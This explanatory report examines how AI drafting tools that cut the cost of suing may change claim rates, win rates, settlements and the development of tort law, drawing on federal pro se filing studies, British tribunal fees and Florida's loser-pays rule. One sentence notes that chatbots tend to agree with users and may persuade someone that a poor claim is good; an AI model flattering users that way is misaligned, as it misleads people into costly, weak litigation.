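The modest price cut does the least good. When suing costs $4,500, the only new plaintiffs are people with weak claims for large sums, because their expected award is slightly more than the cost, while the expected award for people with strong claims for small sums is slightly less. The win rate falls sharply and the claim rate barely changes. The larger cut brings in the people with strong, small claims, and the win rate partly recovers.

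The result depends on the mix of claims below the threshold. If only 100 people had strong, small claims and 600 had weak, large ones, a price of $1,000 would still produce 800 lawsuits, but only 220 would succeed. The claim rate would still rise from 33 to 92 percent, but the company would have to answer 580 claims that fail, compared with 300 in the original population.

The order in which plaintiffs file claims depends on the sums at stake. If the small claims had been for $7,000, they would have filed the strong small claims before the weak large ones.

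The cost of suing also varies between cases. AI mostly cuts the cost of document work, so it should help small claims, including strong ones, more than serious injury claims.

The filing rule, however, uses the claimant's own estimate of her chance of winning, which may be wrong. If she thinks her chance is 30 percent when it is really 10 percent, she will sue over sums too small to justify suing. A contingency-fee lawyer has a financial reason to correct her, but she can skip that check if she can draft the complaint with a chatbot and file it herself.

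### Why win rates at trial mislead

The win rates that people usually quote cover only the small minority of cases that go to trial, which limits their use for judging the new claims. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Tort Cases in Large Counties* reports that claimants won about half of the tort trials in the 75 most populous American counties in the year to June 1992.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein offered an explanation for such even results in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, the claimant wins if the true strength of her case exceeds a threshold set by law, and each side estimates that strength with some error. Suppose the award would be $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The claimant will accept as little as her expected award minus $10,000, and the defendant will pay up to what it expects to lose plus $10,000. They can therefore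 settle unless her estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than 20 percentage points.

When a case is far from the line, both sides can tell who would win, so their estimates agree and they settle. They disagree by more than 20 points mainly when a case is near the line and about equally likely to fall on either side. Claimants therefore win about half of the trials, even if 90% of all claims are strong.

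Win rates at trial are less likely to be near 50 percent when one side has more at stake. A company that fears thousands of similar claims after a defeat will pay extra to settle risky cases and will try the ones it expects to win. The evidence for the model is also mixed. Galanter cites work by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud that found much of the model inconsistent with data on failed settlement talks. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that defendants won three-quarters of malpractice trials.

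Shavell proved in 1996 that trials can produce any win rate when one side knows something the other doesn't. In an example with the same $100,000 award and $10,000 trial costs, half of the developers who face a claim were careless and would lose 80 percent of the time at trial. The other half took care and would lose 20 percent of the time. Only the developer knows which kind it is. The claimant makes a single demand, and if the developer refuses, they go to trial.

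If a claimant demands $30,000, every developer pays. If she demands $90,000, careless developers pay and careful ones refuse. Going to trial against a careful developer leaves her with $10,000 on average. The higher demand brings in $50,000 on average, so she chooses it. Only careful developers go to trial, and claimants win 20 percent of the verdicts.

If instead only the claimants know how strong their cases are, and the developer makes the single offer, the developer does best by offering $10,000. Claimants with weak cases accept and those with strong cases refuse, so claimants win 80 percent of the verdicts, even though the disputes are the same as before. Different starting numbers would give different win rates.

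Malpractice resembles the version in which the defendant knows more than the claimant. Studdert and colleagues found that 23 percent of claims that involved no medical error went to trial, compared with 10 percent of claims that did involve one. Claimants won 21 percent of verdicts but received money in 61 percent of the claims resolved out of court. The verdicts alone would have given the misleading impression that most malpractice claims were baseless. AI developers also know more than claimants about their own precautions, so claimants may lose most trials against them even if most claims have merit.

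Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that trial results are still informative. They examined the Priest-Klein model and models in which one side knows more than the other. They showed that, under plausible assumptions, a change in the law that favours claimants raises their win rate at trial, although settlement makes the increase smaller. But their result assumes that the underlying pool of disputes stays the same, and that pool changes when suing becomes cheaper.

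Changes in the mix of cases that reach juries have misled people before. In *Trends in Tort Litigation* (1987), Hensler describes how the median jury award rose sharply in San Francisco in the early 1980s while it fell in Cook County, Illinois. She thinks the cases had changed, rather than the jurors. San Francisco had sent smaller cases to compulsory arbitration, which left the larger ones for juries. In Cook County, a new rule on shared fault may have encouraged lawyers to take smaller cases to trial.

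If win rates fall as suing gets cheaper, the new claims may be weaker than the old ones, as in every version of the 1,000-person example, but most of them could still be valid. Win rates can also fall when the claims have not changed. If trial costs drop to $2,000 a side in the Priest-Klein model, a disagreement of 4 percentage points about the plaintiff's chance of winning is enough to prevent a settlement. More one-sided cases then go to trial, and the win rate moves away from 50 percent towards the rate for all disputes, which may be lower.

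A better measure is the win rate of the additional claims, which is the increase in wins divided by the increase in lawsuits. In the example, the fall in price from $10,000 to $1,000 adds 700 lawsuits and 420 wins, so the additional claims win 60 percent of the time. With the weaker group of claimants, they win 20 percent of the time. Calculating this rate for real cases requires the outcome of every claim, including settlements, which are usually confidential. It also requires that the earlier claimants' chances of winning have stayed the same. *The New Pro Se* found a higher dismissal rate among AI-written complaints, which raises concern about their quality but can't show how many valid claims would otherwise have gone unfiled.

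### Would more lawsuits improve the law?

More lawsuits could also change the rules that courts apply. George Priest and Paul Rubin argued in separate 1977 articles that judge-made law tends to become more efficient over time, even if judges do not aim for this. An efficient rule, in this sense, puts liability on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply.

Suppose the law makes hospitals pay for the mistakes of a diagnostic AI system, although the developer could prevent them at a fraction of the cost. Hospitals have a strong reason to challenge this rule because it is expensive for them. If a court moved the liability to the developer, the developer would have less reason to challenge the new rule, because taking care costs it less. Bad rules are therefore challenged in court more often than good ones. Thompson notes that Priest's version of this argument works even if judges decide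 at random.

Thompson argues that AI will speed up the process by which lawsuits challenge bad rules in tort law. In contract law, AI makes lawsuits cheaper but also helps people write fuller contracts that prevent disputes. Strangers who injure each other have no contract to improve, so in their case AI only makes lawsuits cheaper. Lower costs also narrow the range of settlements that both sides would accept, so Thompson expects more cases to go to trial. People could then challenge bad rules that had been too expensive to fight.

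But faster change doesn't necessarily make the law better. Suppose that each year a bad rule has a 20 percent chance of being challenged and a good rule has a 10 percent chance, and that judges decide each case by coin toss. In the long run, the rule will be good two thirds of the time, or 20 ÷ (20 + 10). If cheaper lawsuits double both probabilities, that share stays the same and the law reaches it sooner. If they instead add 20 percentage points to each, the law changes even faster, but the rule is good only 57 percent of the time. Cheaper lawsuits also make it worthwhile to challenge a good rule for a small gain.

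Rubin's argument also depends on both sides caring about future cases. He concluded that if only one side does, the law will drift in that side's favour, whether or not the result is efficient. An AI developer expects to face the same legal question again, while most people it injures will sue at most once and care mainly about their own compensation. Lawyers or campaign groups who bring many similar cases could partly offset this imbalance.

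A lawsuit changes the law only if a court rules on the legal question, and other courts generally have to follow the ruling only if it comes from a higher court. Three quarters of the tort cases in the 1992 survey settled. But courts can also issue rulings without a trial. Galanter cites a study of 1,649 cases in which 7 percent ended in a trial and another 24 percent ended through some other decision or settled after an important ruling. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, the parties settled after the judge refused to dismiss the case. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

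Cheaper litigation narrows the range of settlements that both sides would accept, but this may not produce many more trials. If both sides think the claimant has a 50 percent chance of winning $100,000, and a trial costs each of them $10,000, they can settle for anything between $40,000 and $60,000. If a trial costs each of them $2,000, the range shrinks to between $48,000 and $52,000, but they can still settle. Lower costs lead to a trial only when the claimant thinks the claim is worth more than the defendant does. So far, AI has done little to reduce the cost of a trial.

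Thompson expects the greatest change where lawsuits are expensive and the rules are bad, which he thinks may be true of environmental harm. But he acknowledges that the same dollar saving on every lawsuit would matter most where suing is already cheap. Saving $5,000 halves the cost of a $10,000 lawsuit but cuts the cost of a typical malpractice case, $122,140, by only 4 percent. A serious claim against an AI developer is likely to be closer in cost to the malpractice case.

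Baseless suits do not affect the law in Thompson's model, because the claimant always settles or gives up before trial. In practice, a claimant who misjudges her case, or has no lawyer to advise her, may continue until a judge dismisses it in a written opinion. If she argued the case badly and then loses on appeal, the appeal ruling can bind later claimants with better cases.

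## What has happened to court filings since 2022?

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of people who sue in American federal courts without a lawyer has roughly doubled. AI is probably the main reason, though no study has proved it. Most of the new lawsuits concern civil rights, and comparatively few concern injuries.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed about 4.6 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards. (The yearly federal court figures below are also for fiscal years, which end on September 30.) They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, because one product can lead to a huge number of nearly identical suits. During litigation over 3M earplugs in 2020, one Florida district recorded 196,000 filings by people without lawyers, more than 1,400 times its usual number.

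From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of the remaining cases involved a pro se litigant, meaning a party without a lawyer. The share was 11.4 percent in 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

Plaintiffs without lawyers account for the increase. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while those in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If people had simply become less able to afford lawyers, more defendants should have lacked them too.

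In all but six states, self-represented filings were higher in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. A local cause, such as one court opening a help desk, could not produce such a widespread increase.

*The New Pro Se* tested when the trend changed using an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the data before an event and checks whether the level or slope differs afterwards. The share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by 3 points a year afterwards. The share showed no clear jump at the release, which fits gradual adoption. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 it was 22.3 percent, about eight points above the old trend by the model's estimate.

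### Which lawsuits became more common

Shah and Levy divided 86 categories of case into two groups by how often people had gone without a lawyer before AI. The "simple" group includes civil rights, where 51 percent of cases had involved a self-represented party, foreclosure (31 percent) and employment discrimination (18 percent). The "complex" group includes insurance (5 percent), product liability (4 percent) and patents (3 percent). The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one.

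Shah and Levy think this is because writing the complaint is a large part of the work in a simple case, while a complex case also needs long discovery and expert witnesses. Federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for categories that made up 63 percent of the simple cases and none of the complex ones.

Someone injured by a defective AI product would probably bring a product liability claim, which falls in the group where little has changed. But some other injury claims count as simple, including medical malpractice, fraud and "other personal injury". A negligence suit against a chatbot company might count as "other personal injury".

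The two groups also differ less than the percentage-point increases suggest. If self-represented filings doubled everywhere and other filings stayed the same, a category that started at 30 percent self-represented would rise to 46 percent, while one that started at 4 percent would rise only to about 8 percent. Something like this seems to have happened. Shah and Levy report the number of docket entries (the filings, orders and hearings that a court records) both per court and per case. Dividing the per-court figure by the per-case figure suggests that self-represented cases grew by about 88 percent in the simple group and 80 percent in the complex group. However, immigration suits may explain a good part of the complex group's growth, so product liability claims may not have grown nearly as fast.

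According to figures from Zhang and colleagues, self-represented plaintiffs brought 10.3 percent of federal tort cases in 2025, up from an average of 7.9 percent in 2010–2022. Their share of civil rights cases rose from 26 to 38 percent. Given the number of cases filed, these increases amount to roughly 1,000 additional tort suits a year, compared with 10,000 additional civil rights suits.

*The New Pro Se* reports a larger increase for torts: 5.2 percentage points. Both studies use the same federal database, but Zhang and colleagues exclude multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles many similar suits together. Mass injury claims often take this form, so the exclusion may explain the difference. Torts rose less than civil rights cases in both studies.

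Two exceptions support the idea that easier drafting caused the increase. Zhang and colleagues found no increase in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form, so AI saves people little work. In Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims, the share of plaintiffs without a representative fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent.

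### How many complaints did AI help write?

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022. The share of complaints flagged then rose every year, from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the last figure could be off by about five points in either direction. The sample also mixes complaints from lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, and it includes too few from self-represented plaintiffs because the public archive it comes from depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

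Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable. They disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, and in one experiment, paraphrasing AI text reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. False alarms are probably a minor problem here, since Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT. Missed AI text is more likely to distort the result, and would mean the true share is above 18 percent.

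*The New Pro Se* applied its own measure of AI prose to 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases, a broad category of claims under federal statutes. The measure combines three traits: sentences of similar length, a more varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. It ranks each complaint on each trait and flags those with a high average rank. Some people already wrote this way before 2022, so the useful figure is the increase in the share of complaints flagged. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely and by 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

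All three traits were strong in 2.1 percent of freely written complaints before ChatGPT and 8.3 percent afterwards, a larger increase than the separate growth of each trait would produce. The share of flagged complaints also rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weaker evidence because anything that grew steadily in those years would have done the same.

State courts handle more than 90 percent of American civil cases, and researchers have only begun to study AI use there. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes *Detection Objection* (2026), a study of complaints in four state courts. The study found that one AI detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal documents use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases, which makes AI use harder to detect.

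To choose sensible settings, the Stanford team needed documents that AI had certainly helped to write. They used filings that cited invented court decisions, from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. According to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 such cases worldwide by April, about 800 of them in American courts. The count includes only cases in which a judge noticed the error, so it is a poor measure of how common AI use is. The researchers then estimated how many complaints were more like the filings with invented decisions than like filings from before ChatGPT.

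By this method, the AI-assisted share of complaints in Santa Clara rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share was also above a third in San Francisco, and that the figures for both counties exclude debt collection cases. The estimate may still be too low, because people who leave invented citations in their filings are careless users, and the method could miss text that a careful user has edited.

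The range from 10 to 98 percent is a good reason to distrust any detector that nobody has tested on legal documents. Shah and Levy tested their detector for false alarms on the older complaints, but not for missed AI text. The Stanford team found that Pangram either failed to detect AI in court filings or needed extensive tuning. The steep rise since 2023 is therefore more trustworthy than the 18 percent figure.

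### How the new cases end

Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases end within 180 days as before the pandemic, but more happens in each case. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, 38 percent more than the 16.9 before AI. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because the number of self-represented cases grew too, their total docket entries per court rose by 158 percent.

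Outcomes changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60 percent before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent, and losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Self-represented parties won less than 1 percent of cases in both periods.

Settlements matter most for deterrence because they are the cases in which defendants are most likely to have paid something. They rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while all cases ending within 180 days rose from about 2,000 to more than 4,000. About a quarter of the additional cases therefore settled, slightly higher than the earlier rate. This is some evidence that cheap drafting doesn't bring in mostly worthless claims. But the data don't include the sums paid, and a company may settle a weak claim for a small amount to save legal fees. The 180-day limit also excludes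 the cases that go furthest, which may be the strongest.

*The New Pro Se* reports that, among freely written complaints in cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those flagged as probably written with AI's help and 53.6 percent of the others. The defendant had not yet answered when 47.8 percent of the flagged cases ended, compared with 39.0 percent of the others. Plaintiffs won 3 of 47 judgments in flagged cases and 28 of 333 in the rest, but there were too few judgments to show a difference.

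The flagged complaints did worse even though they contained more legal citations (a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4). One possible reason is that federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at adding case law than at drawing out what happened. Another is that people with weaker cases now file. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade someone that a poor claim is a good one. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

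Timing may account for some of the difference. AI use grew quickly, so flagged complaints are newer on average than the others. Many recent cases are still open, and a disproportionate share of those that have ended were dismissed early. Shah and Levy avoided this bias by following every case for the same 180 days. Even if the difference is real, it is compatible with their results. If AI helped write a sixth of the complaints and judges dismissed those 7.5 points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about one point.

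Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes two suits with different outcomes. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to help him sue universities that had rejected his son, alleging discrimination against Asian Americans. None took the case, so he and his son used AI to write the complaints, and they have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. In a case handled by an Ohio law firm, a woman filed five or six very long amended complaints, which the defence lawyer thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. The same lawyer thought her claim was strong enough that she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

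### Is AI the cause?

Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers can't compare people who had it with otherwise similar people who didn't. Zhang and colleagues came closest by using prisoners as a control group. Prisoners file in the same courts as everyone else but generally can't use a chatbot. A new filing fee, a change in record-keeping or a pandemic backlog should affect both groups, so subtracting the change among prisoners from the change among everyone else removes those effects.

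Across 89 federal districts, the self-represented share among non-prisoners rose relative to the share among prisoners after 2022. The relative increase was 0.3 percentage points by 2023, 1.5 points by 2024 and 6.6 points by 2025. Non-prisoners' share had already been rising slowly relative to prisoners' because the prisoners' share was falling, and adjusting for that trend lowers the 2025 estimate to 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also looked for similar breaks starting between 2008 and 2020. The largest increase they found was 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for 2023–2025.

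Prisoners are an imperfect control group, however. About nine in ten of their cases already involved a self-represented party, so that share had little room to rise. They are also less exposed to rent increases and layoffs, so an economic shock could push other people into court without changing the prisoners' figures.

The economy seems to explain only a small part of the increase. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts offers it as an alternative explanation, and Georgetown Law criticises Shah and Levy for ignoring it. Tashea told Law360 that consumer debt and defaults have risen, and that federal filings by self-represented litigants also increased around the Great Recession, by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013. But the recent increase is far larger, with 79 percent more cases in 2025 than in an average year before AI. Hardship should also have raised the share of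 self-represented filers who ask the court to waive its fee because they can't afford it. According to *The New Pro Se*, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. The fall in self-represented defendants is further evidence against a mainly economic explanation.

Political events are harder to rule out as a cause. During the recent surge in immigration enforcement, many detainees petitioned federal courts for release, and the self-represented share of immigration cases rose by 17 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to policy rather than technology. Government actions may also have prompted some of the new civil rights suits, but none of the three federal studies tests for that.

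Detecting AI text in complaints also doesn't settle whether AI caused the increase. Tashea points out that people now use AI for all kinds of writing, so AI text in a complaint does not show that the person would otherwise have stayed out of court. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before, so the increase makes up about 35 percent of recent filings. However, *The New Pro Se* finds visible signs of AI in only about 14 percent of freely written complaints. Either its measure misses most AI use, or AI helped people in ways that leave no trace in the text, such as telling them that they had a claim, or something else caused part of the increase.

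The most direct evidence that AI can lead people to sue comes from Vermont. The federal court there received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in 2024. Shah and Levy found that nearly all of the increase came from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their overdue applications. They had shared instructions online and chosen Vermont because its small court works quickly. One Reddit guide recommends asking Microsoft Copilot to write the petition and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to improve it.

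Even in Vermont, AI was only one cause. The applicants also shared a grievance and had a template to follow. Vermont is also too small to explain the national figures, since leaving it out lowers the 2024 share by only half a percentage point. But it suggests how a fault in a widely used AI product could lead to many lawsuits at once, because other victims can copy the first one who works out how to sue.

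Together, the timing, the kinds of case and the comparison with prisoners make AI the most likely cause of most of the increase. A firmer answer would require an experiment that gives an AI tool to some people with legal problems but not to others, then compares how many in each group sue.

### Did clients leave their lawyers?

Self-represented plaintiffs who would otherwise have hired a lawyer don't add to the claim rate. If many people had switched, the number of cases with lawyers should have fallen. The studies appear to disagree about whether it did.

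| Study | Comparison | Self-represented cases | Cases with lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | 2025 with the 2005–2022 average | +79% | About +7% |
| *The New Pro Se* | Quarterly averages after and before ChatGPT's release | +55% (plaintiffs only) | −3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 with 2022 | +86% | +21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 with 2019 | +62% | −3% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Cases with lawyers were about a fifth lower in 2022 than in 2019, so any comparison that starts in 2022 shows strong growth. The long-run averages show little change. (Shah and Levy describe these filings as essentially constant, and the 7 percent follows from their totals.)

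Plaintiffs switching from lawyers to self-representation can't easily explain the surge. *The New Pro Se* reports that cases with lawyers fell by about 1,000 a quarter, while cases by self-represented plaintiffs rose by about 2,300. Even if the whole drop came from people choosing to sue alone, it would account for less than half of the increase. This assumes that cases with lawyers would otherwise have stayed level. If they would have grown, more people may have switched.

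The plaintiffs also look like newcomers. Among the freely written complaints, 79 percent of the flagged ones came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the rest. Some of these people may have sued in other courts or over other matters, but the difference makes it unlikely that AI is mainly helping a small group of habitual litigants file more often.

### The missing evidence from state courts

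Federal court records are a poor source of evidence about most injury claims. Federal courts can generally hear a state-law claim, such as an ordinary tort claim, only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Their $405 filing fee is about double the median in state courts, and their standards for a complaint are stricter. Shah and Levy therefore expect AI to have a larger effect on state courts.

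The available state figures are too early to test this. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* cites National Center for State Courts data showing that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Contract disputes drove the increase, while tort filings did not rise. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, said that court administrators don't know whether AI contributed. It probably contributed little, because the self-represented share in federal courts had not yet risen in 2023, and Pangram flagged only 1 percent of that year's federal complaints.

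The 1,000 people in the earlier example who each lost $8,000 to a faulty AI agent would normally have to sue in state court. If AI had already led to many more claims of that size, the studies of federal courts would miss them.

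## What did earlier changes in the price of suing do?

The effect of AI tools on lawsuits is hard to isolate because the tools reached everyone at the same time and spread gradually. Governments have sometimes changed the price of suing on a known date, which makes it easier to see how claimants responded. The clearest example is Britain, where in July 2013 the government began charging workers to bring employment claims. The Supreme Court ended the charges four years later.

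### British employment tribunal fees

Employment tribunals hear most British disputes about workers' statutory rights, including unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Before July 2013, bringing a claim was free, and the losing side rarely had to pay the winner's legal costs. The fees introduced that month totalled £390 for a simple claim, such as one over unpaid wages, and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as unfair dismissal. Claimants paid part at the start and the rest before the hearing. These figures come from the Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), which Employment Cases Update reproduces in full.

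The government wanted tribunal users to bear more of the cost. It also hoped to deter weak claims and encourage early settlement. Officials could not predict how many people would stop claiming, so they worked with two guesses, that claims would fall by 1 percent or by 5 percent for every £100 of fee. Even at the higher rate, a £390 fee would deter only about one claimant in five.

Claims fell by 66 to 70 percent after the fees began. Individuals brought 53,844 claims in the year before the fees and 18,480 in the year after, according to Legal Action Group's *Workers priced out of justice* (2017). Simple claims fell more than complex ones, even though their fee was lower.

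Two other things may have contributed. The economy was improving, so employers were dismissing fewer people. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017), which the judgment quotes, estimated that this would have reduced individual claims by about 8 percent. Eurofound, an EU research agency, points out that the government had also made conciliation compulsory. Before suing, a worker now had to spend up to a month trying to settle through Acas, the public conciliation service.

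Claims rose sharply after the fees ended, even though conciliation stayed compulsory, which helps to separate these explanations. Individuals brought 10,996 claims from April to June 2018, 165 percent more than in the same months of 2017, according to the New Law Journal (2018). That is about 82 percent of the quarterly average in the year before the fees. Conciliation or the stronger economy might explain why the other 18 percent or so did not return, but the fees almost certainly explain most of the rest of the earlier fall.

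Claims for small sums recovered fastest. Irwin Mitchell's *Huge increase in employment tribunal claims since fees abolished* (2017) reports that claims over unpaid wages rose from 549 in July 2017 to 2,926 in August, although some of those workers may have been waiting for the judgment. The share of claimants with no representative also rose, from 9 percent in 2016/17 to 17 percent in 2017/18, according to Mondaq's *Increase in employment tribunal claims following abolition of tribunal fees*. By the spring of 2018, the tribunals had 130 percent more unresolved cases than a year earlier.

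The government had expected fee waivers to protect people who couldn't pay. It predicted that at least 24 percent of claimants would get a full waiver and another 53 percent a partial one. By 2016 only about 29 percent were getting either. A worker whose household had £3,000 in savings got no reduction, however low her income, and a redundancy payment could put her over that limit.

### Why the fees didn't filter out weak claims

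The Ministry of Justice's review found that the share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees came in, whereas it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The government conceded in court that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead. myBarrister's *Success rate at employment tribunals declines with increase in the cost* puts the success rate at about 6 percent in one quarter of 2015/16, compared with 11 percent in 2012/13.

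This doesn't prove that the average claim got weaker. Employers tend to settle the strongest claims, and compulsory conciliation may have removed some of them before they reached a tribunal. But if the fees had been good at filtering out weak claims, there should have been some sign of it in the results, and there wasn't.

Some simple arithmetic suggests why. A tribunal could order a losing employer to refund the fee, and normally did so, but many employers never paid. A government study from shortly before the fees found that, even after taking enforcement action, 49 percent of successful claimants got all their money, 16 percent got part of it and 35 percent got nothing. Suppose for simplicity that half of losing employers pay in full and the rest pay nothing. If a worker has no other costs, her claim is worth bringing when

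*chance of winning × ½ × (sum at stake + fee) > fee*

The table shows the chance of winning that she needs.

| Sum at stake | Fee | If every losing employer pays | If half of them pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £390 | 44% | 88% |
| £900 | £390 | 30% | 60% |
| £5,000 | £1,200 | 19% | 39% |
| £15,000 | £1,200 | 7% | 15% |

The second row is typical of wage disputes, since the median award for unpaid wages in 2013 was £900. The fees filtered claims mostly by size, because a worker with an 80 percent chance of recovering £500 would lose money on average by claiming, while one with a 20 percent chance of winning £15,000 would gain.

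Awards changed as this predicts. In 2012/13, 34 percent of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000. By 2015/16 only 8 percent did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. Someone who looked only at awards might have concluded that claims had improved.

A small study by Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal problems, also suggests that the fees stopped good claims. Eurofound's *UK fees regime for employment tribunals hits women and the low paid* reports that the charity examined 182 of its cases from the summer of 2014. It judged that four in five had at least an even chance of success, but only 31 percent of those were likely or certain to go ahead. For claims worth £1,000 or less, the share was under a quarter. The charity opposed the fees and assessed the cases itself, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

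The fees also did not clearly encourage settlement. Acas settled 33 percent of tribunal claims in the year before the fees came in and 31 percent in 2015/16. Commentators told the government's review that some employers were putting off negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

### The Supreme Court on who benefits from a claim

In July 2017 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the fees had been unlawful from the start because they prevented access to justice. The government had argued that a fee only does this if people cannot pay it, and suggested that a family could save up by going without clothing and social activities for a month or more. Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, thought people should not have to give up ordinary and reasonable spending to enforce their rights. He added that even an affordable fee can block access if it makes a claim pointless, since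 no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 unless she was nearly certain of winning and of getting paid.

Lord Reed also rejected the economics behind the scheme. The government's impact assessment had assumed that a claim benefits only the people involved in it, and so had counted free tribunal claims as a loss to society. Lord Reed replied that employers respect workers' rights partly because they know that workers can sue, even though few ever do. He also cited *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which has benefited many people besides Mrs Donoghue because it established in 1932 that manufacturers must take care for the safety of the people who use their products.

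Supporters of AI liability make the same argument about deterrence that the court used here to strike down a fee for suing. But the argument rests on principle, not on evidence of how employers behaved while fewer workers were suing.

### Florida's loser-pays experiment

A flat fee costs the same whether a claim is strong or weak, at least until the case is over, while a loser-pays rule makes the price of suing depend on the result. Florida applied such a rule to medical malpractice claims for injuries from July 1980 until October 1985. Doctors had asked for the rule, hoping it would discourage baseless claims.

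Suppose a trial costs each side $10,000. The table shows the average gain from suing under each rule.

| Sum at stake and chance of winning | Each side pays its own costs | Loser pays both sides' costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, 80% | +$70,000 | +$76,000 |
| $100,000, 10% | $0 | −$8,000 |
| $8,000, 80% | −$3,600 | +$2,400 |
| $8,000, 50% | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |

Loser-pays makes strong claims more attractive and weak ones less so. It can make a strong claim worth bringing even when the costs exceed the sum at stake, as in the third row. When both sides spend the same amount, the dividing line between strong and weak claims is a 50 percent chance of winning. The 1,000 victims of the faulty AI agent had exactly that chance, so the rule would not have helped them. A claimant who loses also faces a $20,000 bill, which many people would not risk even on a good case.

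Snyder and Hughes published the first study of the Florida rule in 1990. Their follow-up, *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (1995), found that under loser-pays, claimants won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements. They concluded that the claims had become stronger. *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) studied the same question using a larger set of insurance records. In the table below, the first figure is for claims under the usual American rule and the second is for those under loser-pays.

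| | Snyder and Hughes's two studies | Helland and Yoon |
|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 44% → 54% | 36% → 33% |
| Remaining claims that settled | 81% → 88% | 79% → 74% |
| Claimants' win rate at trial | 11% → 22% | 17% → 25% |

The studies all found that win rates rose, but they differ on whether claimants dropped and settled more of their claims or fewer. Helland and Yoon's main sample covers only claims that had reached a court, which explains why fewer of them were dropped overall. But when they used a broader sample like the earlier one, claimants still dropped fewer claims under loser-pays. The earlier studies took many of their American-rule cases from the mid-1970s, when settlement may have been less common for other reasons. The widespread idea that loser-pays made Florida's patients abandon more claims is therefore doubtful.

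A higher win rate doesn't prove the claims were stronger, because loser-pays also changes which cases go to trial. In the earlier settlement example, with $100,000 at stake and trial costs of $10,000 a side, the parties could disagree by up to 20 percentage points about the claimant's chances and still settle. Under loser-pays the limit is about 17 points, because they also disagree about who will end up paying the costs. So some cases that would have settled go to trial instead, and those cases may be unusual.

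Helland and Yoon dealt with this by assuming that the additional trials under loser-pays were the ones with the largest awards. Among claims that nobody dropped, judges or juries decided 26 percent under loser-pays and 21 percent under the American rule. If loser-pays only ever adds trials, about a fifth of the trials under it were additional. Helland and Yoon removed the fifth with the largest awards. The median award among the rest was still $334,639, compared with $225,071 under the American rule (both in 2011 dollars). The average award might have gone up or down.

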